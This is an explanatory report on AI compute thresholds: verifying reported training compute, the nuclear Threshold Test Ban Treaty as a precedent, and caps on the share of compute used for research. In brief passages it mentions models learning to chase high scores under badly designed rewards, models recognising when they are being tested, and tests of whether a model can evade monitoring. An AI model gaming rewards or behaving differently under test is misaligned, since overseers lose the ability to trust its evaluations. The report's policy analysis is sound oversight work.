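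A regulator may care about both aims, since dangerous skills soon spread beyond frontier models. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by only six to seven months. The California Legislature had already accepted, in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

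### What a training total leaves out

Some gains in capability take little additional training compute, so no threshold will fully capture them. One source of such gains is training done after the long initial run. Kaplan published figures comparing pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after that initial run, with scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

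OpenAI's models show a wider gap. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The later o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed pre-training loss as a speed limit for the industry. GPT-4.5 would have reached such a limit before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan added that limiting only pre-training might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores.

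A rule that counts every stage of training, as the EU's does, would include the compute used after pre-training, but the increase might look small. If later training makes up 20 percent of the total, as Erben and colleagues reported for DeepSeek's R1, it adds only a quarter to the pre-training figure. A regulator looking only at totals might therefore miss a large change in what the model can do.

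Developers can also build on someone else's model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* identifies three ways to do this, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of one, and expanding one. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold, but the company performed less than a fifth of it. Whether the model crosses the threshold depends on whether the rule counts the original developer's compute.

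California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have dealt with part of this problem through a separate test. It would have covered a fine-tuned version of an already covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used more compute than a threshold set by a state agency. The test would have missed fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, however useful the result.

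The fourth loophole is extra compute at the time of use. A model can try a problem many times and keep its best answer, or reason at greater length before it answers. Ansari suggests, as an illustration, that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that works this way. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. A thousand attempts of that length at one hard problem would take 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the 10^24 used in training. A million such problems would take 2 × 10^24, twice the training compute, and none of it would count toward the model's training total.

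Ansari surveyed the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code and found that none of them covers the compute used to run a model. Lowering the training threshold would cover more models, but it wouldn't distinguish models that their owners run sparingly from those they run a thousand times per question.

### What reports could add

The public data on efficiency are weak partly because developers keep their compute totals secret, and mandatory reports could help. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law is supposed to produce evidence for later policy, and revising a threshold would be an obvious use for that evidence if the reports are accurate.

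If developers reported compute by training stage, a regulator could measure efficiency directly. For example, if one model reached a certain score on a hacking test after 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a year later another reached the same score after 2 × 10^25, that would suggest a threefold gain. For hacking, at least, twenty such pairs from several developers would be better evidence than a study of text prediction that ends in 2023. The breakdown would also show whether the later stages of training had come to use too much compute to leave out of the count.

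Evaluation results can show the smallest amount of compute that has produced a dangerous skill. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP passes a test and experts find the result alarming, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high for a rule aimed at danger. A threshold meant to last two years should be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the compute needed for the same skill falls threefold each year. If evaluators examine fifty models just above the threshold and find nothing worrying, they have a decent case for raising it.

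Developers below the threshold don't file reports, so the regulator can learn which reported models pose little risk but not which unreported models are dangerous. It could raise the threshold year after year on excellent evidence that covers only the models above it. A small programme of tests on models below the threshold would help to correct for this. Evaluators could begin with open-weight models, which they can run without the developer's permission.

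Incident reports can also reveal some of what the threshold misses. If a third of serious incidents involve models below it, either the threshold is too high or compute is a poor filter for that kind of incident. The regulator would also need to know how much people use each model, because a popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one.

California may soon collect more of this information. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for stronger rules, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*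 (2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, adds that developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and report every quarter how they divide their compute. The quarterly figures alone wouldn't show where a training threshold should be, but a regulator could use them to see that progress was about to speed up and that the next review should happen sooner.

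The number of models above the threshold is the easiest figure to collect and to misuse. It shows whether the regulator has enough staff. If the number triples and the models are dangerous, the regulator needs more evaluators. Raising the threshold would instead exempt some of those models from reporting.

### Rules for choosing the next number

The obvious way to use these reports is in a scheduled expert review, like the yearly one that California's Department of Technology must carry out, but acting on its findings takes time. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. If experts set a threshold in January 2027 to cover models with a particular skill, and efficiency improves threefold before the law takes effect, the threshold will already be three times too high.

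Experts can allow for the delay by choosing a threshold that suits the date when it will take effect. Lawmakers could also provide that a formula changes the threshold whenever the reviewers miss their deadline, so that a delay does not leave the old number in place. Under SB 1047, if the state agency had set no new threshold by 1 January 2027, the old definition would have stayed in force until it did.

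Such a formula could index the threshold to algorithmic efficiency, for example by dividing it by three each year. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year in much the same way. But governments have long-established methods for measuring inflation, and no comparable method exists for measuring algorithmic efficiency. Depending on which end of Ho and colleagues' range is right, a threshold of 10^26 should fall to 1.7 × 10^25 or to 6.7 × 10^23 after three years, a difference of about 25 times.

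For a reporting threshold, that uncertainty is tolerable if the law restricts how much the threshold can change each year and sets a floor that it can't go below without a review. An automatic cut to a compute limit, however, could make a planned run illegal because of a disputed statistic, so someone accountable should have to approve the cut.

A threshold set relative to the largest known run, like the one-tenth formula that Erben and colleagues suggest, requires no estimate of efficiency and keeps the workload fairly steady. But the largest run may not produce the most capable model. If the outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos is right, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^26, which would exempt most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. If the largest run was instead 10^26, the threshold would be 10^25 and would probably cover many more of them.

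Supporters can reply that the formula should use only verified totals and that the law can cap the result, for example at 10^26. A cap would solve the worst of the problem, but it would also make the threshold fixed again once the largest run passed 10^27. The formula is therefore best used to divide evaluators' time among models that already have to report.

A capability trigger replaces compute with a model's capabilities as the deciding measure. In a proposal of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked American lawmakers to make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Kaplan also prefers to use several measures, including capability scores after training and direct tests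 of whether a model can evade monitoring.

MIRI objects that the test results may come too late for anyone to contain the model. Testing the model at intervals during training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Tests can also miss things. Kaplan acknowledges that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

A capability trigger may be most useful for moving the compute threshold. Once one model shows an alarming capability in testing, the regulator would set the threshold at the compute used to train that model, minus an allowance for better algorithms. Developers planning runs above it would have to report before starting. The regulator would then have advance notice of later models, but not of the first. That might not be enough for a limit on catastrophic capabilities, because the first model could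 do the damage. This is the main reason to set such a limit well below the level at which danger is expected.

### Covering companies instead of models

Lawmakers could avoid needing much of this evidence by covering developers above a certain size, along with all their advanced models. A regulator can find a company's revenue or research spending in its audited accounts, without estimating how quickly algorithms improve. Large companies would also stay covered when they trained a very capable model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic may have done several times in 2026.

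California's law includes a revenue test, but it matters only for companies that have also passed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that earned $10 billion a year from models just below that threshold would fall outside the law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test late in the drafting to avoid burdening smaller startups. It set the figure at $100 million, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

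The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, listed several signs of a company's size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than 500 employees in AI work, and training with more than 10^26 FLOP. A commission could adjust the compute threshold. The initiative also had a separate requirement about what the company's systems could do.

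This approach works least well for small companies, as SB 53's findings suggest. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that costs $70 million to train today will cost about $2 million in two years. A firm with twenty employees could afford that without meeting any of the size tests. Company size also can't replace a compute figure in a cap on training runs, because the cap has to set how large a run may be.

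For reporting, though, lawmakers can combine the two kinds of test. Large developers could report every run above 10^25, as Anthropic suggests, while smaller ones report only runs above 10^26 and any model a regulator singles out. Lowering the threshold for large developers would add no work for small ones, and the regulator could revise that threshold more often.

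## How well can reported compute be verified?

Regulators mostly take developers' compute totals on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the UK and the US under its revoked executive order all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A company that understates its total to stay below a reporting threshold avoids some paperwork and testing. With a legal limit on training compute, understating the total could let the company build a model that its rivals are forbidden to build, so a limit needs much better checks than a reporting rule.

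Before a reported total can support a limit, inspectors have to establish that the declared run used the compute claimed and that no large run went undeclared. They can check the declared run by examining machines they already know about, but ruling out an undeclared run requires a search for machines they don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this search is the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls.

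### Checking a declared run

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP and a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer reports that 10,000 H100 chips ran for 21 days at half their peak speed.

An inspector can start by counting the developer's chips, which puts a ceiling on the total compute. At full peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 21 days, so an inspector can't tell from the count alone whether the developer obeyed the 10^25 FLOP limit. With only 5,000 H100s, the developer could not have exceeded the limit in that time.

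AI chips can be counted using sales and shipping records, or a registry that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction. This looks practical because few companies supply the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. A chip can also help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

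Inspectors who visit the data centre can compare serial numbers with the registry, look for unlisted chips and see how the chips are networked. Visits are labour-intensive, and they don't show what the chips computed earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter arrangement in which inspectors have continuous access to the chips and tamper-proof cameras monitor them when no inspector is present.

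If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider has records of how long they ran. The declared run should appear as about 5 million chip-hours, so the developer would need to explain a bill for 7 million. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was right 95 percent of the time across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Cloud records also exclude computers the developer owns, and one provider can't see what a customer does with another, so a regulator would have to combine the providers' records.

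An inspector can check the content of the run by repeating part of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks some intervals at random, retrains each from the copy saved at its start, and checks that the result matches the copy saved at its end. If a log has 1,000 intervals and 5 percent of them are false, an inspector who repeats 60 has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false interval. Repeating 60 intervals uses 6 percent of the original compute, which would cost a little under $400,000 at the rental price given earlier.

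A successful repeat shows that the log is accurate but not that it is complete. To check completeness, the inspector has to compare the log with the chip-hours. If the logged work accounts for all 5 million hours, the developer had no time on those chips for another run. If it accounts for only 3.5 million, the inspector should ask about the other 1.5 million.

Electricity use gives a rougher check. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, or roughly 5 million kilowatt-hours over 21 days. If the site used only 1 million, the declared run didn't happen there as described. A high reading is harder to interpret, because climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Network meters can help narrow down the possibilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification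 of Frontier AI* describes power and bandwidth meters that could be added to existing data centres and would detect tampering, though they would not reveal the computation itself.

The most direct method is attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement about its own use. The H100 already has counters for its operations and a secure area with secret keys built in at the factory. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's low-level software may be able to tamper with them. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that the secure features did not yet support work spread across many chips, such as large training runs. He cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop proper meters, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to enter use.

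Ansari graded each method by how close it is to practical use. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis had graded several of the same methods a year earlier in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). They used "high" for methods with no remaining technological hurdles and "low" for methods without a working prototype.

| Method | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Sales and shipping records, or a registry | Barnett and colleagues: high for tracking shipments. Ansari: near-term for a registry |
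| Data-centre inspection | Entry to the site | Barnett and colleagues: high. Ansari: deployable now |
| Cloud records | Providers' billing and usage data | Ansari: deployable now |
| Partial re-runs | Logs, saved parameters and training data | Ansari: needs research and development |
| Power measurement | Utility records or meters on site | Ansari: deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI training |
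| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips and keys that both sides trust | Barnett and colleagues: low. Ansari: needs research and development for use between rival states |

The two sets of grades are not fully independent, because Ansari relies on Barnett and colleagues for some of his. Both sets also leave out political obstacles. Inspecting a data centre needs no new technology, for example, but a government has to allow it.

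A regulator could roughly check a developer's declared compute total today by combining chip counts, provider records and electricity readings, but it could not yet get a trustworthy total from the chips themselves.

### Searching for undeclared runs

Investigators can begin searching for undeclared runs by tracing the world's supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million to be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's separate survey of large data centres located only 15 percent of the chips.

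Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, but a plausible explanation is that a small data centre needs about the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s. They can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if somebody is actively hiding it.

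Lowering a limit tenfold means that inspectors have to find sites one-tenth the size. At half of peak speed, a developer needs about 6,400 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and about 640 for 10^25. Satellites might miss both sites, but the larger one has more invoices, higher electricity bills and more employees who might talk. A body with the power to lower a limit should first have to show that its inspectors can find the smaller sites.

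Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection estimate on a single open-source study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But detection could also become harder if developers learn to train the largest models without a large site. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents, according to Ansari, though these are far smaller than the largest models.

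### Readings close to the limit

Even when inspectors find every run, their estimates of its compute will have errors. Suppose the limit is 10^25, each estimate is within 20 percent of the true total, and the estimate for one run is 1.1 × 10^25. That estimate doesn't prove a violation, because the true total could be anywhere from 9.2 × 10^24, which is legal, to 1.4 × 10^25.

An agreement can allow for measurement error by setting one level below the limit and another above it. If the limit is 10^25, a run of exactly that size would give a reading between 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. A reading below that range therefore shows that the developer obeyed the limit, and a reading above it shows that the developer did not. If the reading fell within the range, inspectors would ask for more records or repeat more of the run, but nobody would accuse the developer of breaking the limit.

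The disadvantage is that some violations escape accusation. A developer that used 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP might get a reading of 1.12 × 10^25. Only above 1.5 × 10^25 would every possible reading be high enough for an accusation. The gap shrinks as measurement improves:

| Largest error | Warning level | Accusation level | Every run above this gets an accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
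| 20 percent | 8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 5 percent | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The top row uses the accuracy that the EU asks of developers' own estimates. If a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be dangerous and the limit is 10^25, an error of 20 percent is just about acceptable, but 30 percent is too large.

Warnings can also come during a run. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. The regulator could then ask questions before a developer reached the threshold.

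Inspectors can reduce random errors by combining methods. Two independent estimates, each with a 20 percent error, give an average with an error of about 14 percent. But averaging doesn't help if the estimates share a mistake. If inspectors assume that a developer's chips run at half of peak speed when they really run at 35 percent, every estimate based on that assumption will be 43 percent too high, however many runs they measure. The United States made this kind of mistake when it measured Soviet nuclear tests.

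### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The choice of 150 had little to do with verification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The Americans then raised it to 150 because the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits.

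Weapon designers couldn't predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 145 kilotons might produce 155. The two governments agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists. Either side could still ask for consultations about a breach. This allowance covered errors in predicting a yield but did not settle how to handle errors in measuring one.

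American scientists estimated a Soviet yield in two steps. They measured the strength of the seismic waves at stations around the world, and then converted it to kilotons with a formula:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

The Americans had worked out A and B in the formula mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Different rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan meant that an explosion of the same size gave a stronger signal there, so without the right correction the formula overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The Americans had seen the same problem at home, where the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965.

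In 1974, US officials put the uncertainty in their yield estimates at a factor of two. If the Soviet Union tested a 150-kiloton weapon, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this uncertainty because they reasoned that the United States would notice repeated violations, and that a single violation would bring little military advantage.

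Neither country ratified the treaty at first, but both said in 1976 that they would observe the limit. The US Air Force soon began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. President Carter's administration protested in private, and the Soviet government denied the charge. In 1977 an Air Force review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction. To be safe, it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. This made the United States less likely to miss a violation, but more likely to see one where none had happened.

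From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed such accusations to a failure to account properly for geology when estimating yields. With the best correction, a few estimates were still above 150 kilotons, but all were within the range expected by chance if the Soviets were obeying the limit.

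Officials also misinterpreted the uncertainty. One told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of producing an estimate of 150 or lower, and the same chance of producing one above 600. A government that cheated therefore couldn't count on measurement error to hide it.

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians put a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb and estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened it. The administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate. It added that verification is partly political,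 because somebody has to decide how much risk of an undetected violation is acceptable.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the American test, which would have put it over the limit. Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. The State Department said that the test was within the limit, and it was probably right. If the true yield was 140, CORRTEX was at most 16 percent too high, well within its stated uncertainty.

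Negotiators finished new verification protocols in June 1990. The protocols provided for on-site inspection of any test planned above 35 kilotons and CORRTEX-type measurement of any planned above 50, along with seismic monitoring. Both levels were well below the limit, so a country could lawfully exceed them but then had to let the other side check. These levels worked much like reporting thresholds set below a cap.

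The United States had already softened its accusation. In February 1990, its yearly report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation" and referred only to what "past evidence suggested". The Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The limit was still 150 kilotons, but each side could now measure the other's tests better and judged them differently.

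The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with leading to ratification. Van der Vink and Paine think the long delay had more to do with American disagreement over whether to limit testing at all. They were not neutral, since they favoured a complete test ban and van der Vink had directed the study for Congress. But the Cold War was also ending, so better instruments can't be the whole explanation. The case for a larger site correction is stronger because it depends on geology rather than on people's motives.

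The parties to a compute agreement could avoid some of this trouble by calibrating their instruments at the start. They could carry out training runs of a known size in several kinds of data centre while inspectors recorded the power use, chip-hours and network traffic. A technical body could later replace a correction that proved wrong without changing the limit, but only if the agreement had given it that power in advance. The American and Soviet governments negotiated their new protocols before ratification, and the Senate considered them together with the treaty, so the case doesn't show that the governments could have changed the protocols later without the Senate's consent.

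### Assurance and secrecy

Better measurement usually requires more access, and access can reveal things that have nothing to do with compliance. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. An article in the defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks uses the dispute to argue that AI verification will face the same difficulty.

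An inspector who checks a training run might learn how quickly a country can bring its chips into use, where its shortages are, which data centres do military work and how a company trains its best models. Missile silos are easier to inspect because they have one purpose, while a data centre may serve chatbot customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. The risk grows as analysis improves, because a government can store today's compliance data and extract more from it in ten years.

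Supporters of verification reply that inspectors don't need to see everything. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests confidential computing, in which the developer and the inspector agree on a program and run it on private data. Each sees the result but not the other's data. It also suggests neutral data centres that rival governments build and guard together, where inspectors could repeat part of a run without taking the model away. Tamper-detecting meters reveal even less, because they record only electricity and network traffic.

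The War on the Rocks article proposes a useful test for all these methods, called filterability: the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. For example, a meter could report only whether a site had used more than a set amount of electricity that week. The inspected government could examine the meter to confirm that it sent only a yes or no. Even these weekly reports would show roughly when a laboratory does its large runs. Yearly reports would reveal less, but inspectors might learn of a violation up to a year late.

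These methods reduce the conflict but don't remove it. The UN board warns that confidential computing is probably not secure against everything a state could do. Experts also disagree about whether hardware checks between states are possible. The optimists the board consulted expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought such checks could never work.

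Secrecy is easier to manage within one country, because a regulator can promise confidentiality and a court can punish leaks. Between rival countries, secrecy may restrict how low a limit can go. A limit of 10^26 FLOP lets inspectors concentrate on the largest data centres, while lowering it to 10^25 would bring in many smaller ones, including some that a government would not want inspected.

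## How could reports support limits on research and deployment capacity?

If developers regularly reported how they divide their compute, a regulator could cap the share they use to make AI more capable, and later lower the cap without asking for new information. A limit on the size of each training run is much narrower, because developers also use compute for experiments and for running finished models.

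### What a limit on training runs leaves out

If a law limited each training run to 10^26 FLOP, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips running at half of peak speed could complete a run of that size in about 23 days. In a year, it could legally do fifteen such runs in a row, or about 1,500 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. It could also use the chips to run finished models, either for customers or for programming and research inside the company.

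That internal use may already be speeding up AI development considerably. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' skill at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers believed help from AI explained much of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. If the estimate is right, a company can speed up its research by running more copies of a model it already has.

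*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes another problem, called a software overhang. If a government delays training runs but research continues, developers accumulate better algorithms that they haven't yet used. Suppose the delay lasts two years and efficiency improves threefold a year. The first 10^26 FLOP run after the delay would then produce a model as good as a 9 × 10^26 FLOP run would have before it. Progress could come in a sudden burst, and in the meantime somebody could steal the unused algorithms. Lifland therefore wants to slow the research as well as the training runs.

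### How a developer would report its compute

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies. The group's main proposal for slowing research is verified compute allocation disclosure. A developer would regularly report how it divides its computing power among uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this would work.

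The developer starts by logging every job on its chips. The entry for an experiment records the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, the code, the datasets and any AI agents that the job started. When a model answers a customer or an employee, the entry records which model it was, how many tokens it processed and whether the exchange will be used in later training. The log also includes a transcript, unless the developer has promised not to keep one.

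Next, the developer converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If a newer chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, 10,000 hours on it count as 25,000. The ratio affects the share of compute attributed to research. If a developer uses 100,000 H100s for customers and 40,000 of the newer chips for research, research takes up 50 percent of its compute at a ratio of 2.5, but 44 percent at a ratio of 2. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their ratios so that a developer couldn't quietly choose a convenient one.

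The developer then sorts the jobs by purpose, using AI classifiers and human reviewers. "Capabilities" work includes training stronger models, experiments with algorithms and data, preparing training data, and running models to help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The developer separately estimates how much of its compute is idle, for example because chips are broken, on standby or newly delivered.

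In Dean and Larsen's example of a company under no restrictions, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research. Another 2 percent serves customers but produces data the company trains on, which brings the total to 66 percent. The rest is other customer use (19 percent), checks for misuse (4 percent), other research (4 percent) and idle chips (7 percent). In their example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities research falls to 20 percent and customers get 51 percent.

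The company would publish these figures, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 of the projects it had classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities research, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be about 45 percent. The auditor would still have to look at the code, since a company can write a misleading description.

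California's recommended quarterly reports on how developers divide their compute would be a slower version of this. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53 and later moving to financial disclosures, where false statements have more serious legal consequences. That move may be important because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains, Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy that it takes more seriously.

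### Lowering the cap

Suppose a company has computing power equal to one million H100s. In two weeks it has 336 million H100-hours to divide among its uses. A cap on capabilities research would have these effects:

| Share for capabilities research | H100-hours in two weeks | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 66 percent (no cap) | 222 million | 660,000 |
| 20 percent | 67 million | 200,000 |
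| 10 percent | 34 million | 100,000 |
| 5 percent | 17 million | 50,000 |

To lower the cap from 20 to 10 percent, the regulator changes the number it compares with the reported share. It needs legal authority to do this, but not a new reporting system. The company keeps the same log and categories, and the auditor visits the same data centres.

Measurement error limits how low a regulator can set the cap. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their system is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even then, though this is their own estimate, not the result of an audit. If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 20 percent might really use 26, which is still far below 66. A company that reports 5 percent might use 11, more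 than twice a 5 percent cap. The regulator could therefore adopt a 20 percent cap with an audit too inaccurate for a 5 percent cap.

A fixed share also lets research grow with the company. If the company's computing power increases 2.5-fold in a year, a 20 percent share rises from 200,000 H100s to 500,000. The regulator would have to lower the cap to 8 percent to keep research at its original level. Capping H100-hours instead of a percentage would avoid this and remove the incentive to keep old chips plugged in just to raise the total.

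In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested limiting capabilities research by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. A developer might have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. The government would measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, and change the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

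The group also points out that any constant percentage would provide most of the extra time while AI was still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. This is a good reason to make the cap adjustable from the start. A law could allow 20 percent at first and 10 percent once models can do most of a software engineer's work.

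### Limits on total computing power

A government could instead limit the combined computing speed of a developer's chips, as some treaty proposals do. At about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the number in the revoked US cluster rule, would allow about 100,000 H100s. It would allow only about 50,000 if the regulator used the chip's faster 8-bit speed, so the rule has to specify the precision of the arithmetic. Setting the limit in FLOP/s rather than in number of chips keeps it from becoming looser every time a developer replaces old chips with faster ones.

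A limit on total computing power is easier to verify than a cap on the share used for research, because inspectors can check it from an inventory of chips without deciding what each job was for. But lowering the total limit costs developers more, so they may resist it more than a lower research cap. If a regulator halves the limit to 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a developer at the old limit has to switch off or sell 50,000 H100s. If the regulator instead halves the research cap from 20 to 10 percent, the developer can use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

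### Limits on running models

Ansari also explains why existing compute thresholds exclude the compute used to run models. Their drafters focused on regulating the trained model, which made sense when a few laboratories did a few very long training runs that largely determined what AI could do.

Running a model is also harder to supervise than training one. A training run is one large job by an identifiable developer, whereas a popular model answers a huge number of small requests, many sent automatically by other software. Monitoring individual requests also affects users' privacy more than counting a training run's operations does. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models and found that fifteen have a technical basis in existing commercial products. None would be adequate against a powerful state that ran the models itself and wanted to evade the rules.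 Measures that rely on large providers also miss models that people download and run on their own machines.

A limit on deployment would need to control something more specific than electricity or chips, such as the number of copies running at once. A rough estimate is:

copies ≈ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak used) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

A developer whose chips have a combined peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s can run about one million copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, if the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. If the developer then makes an equally capable model with 50 billion active parameters, it can run about two million copies on the same chips. To keep the number at one million, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

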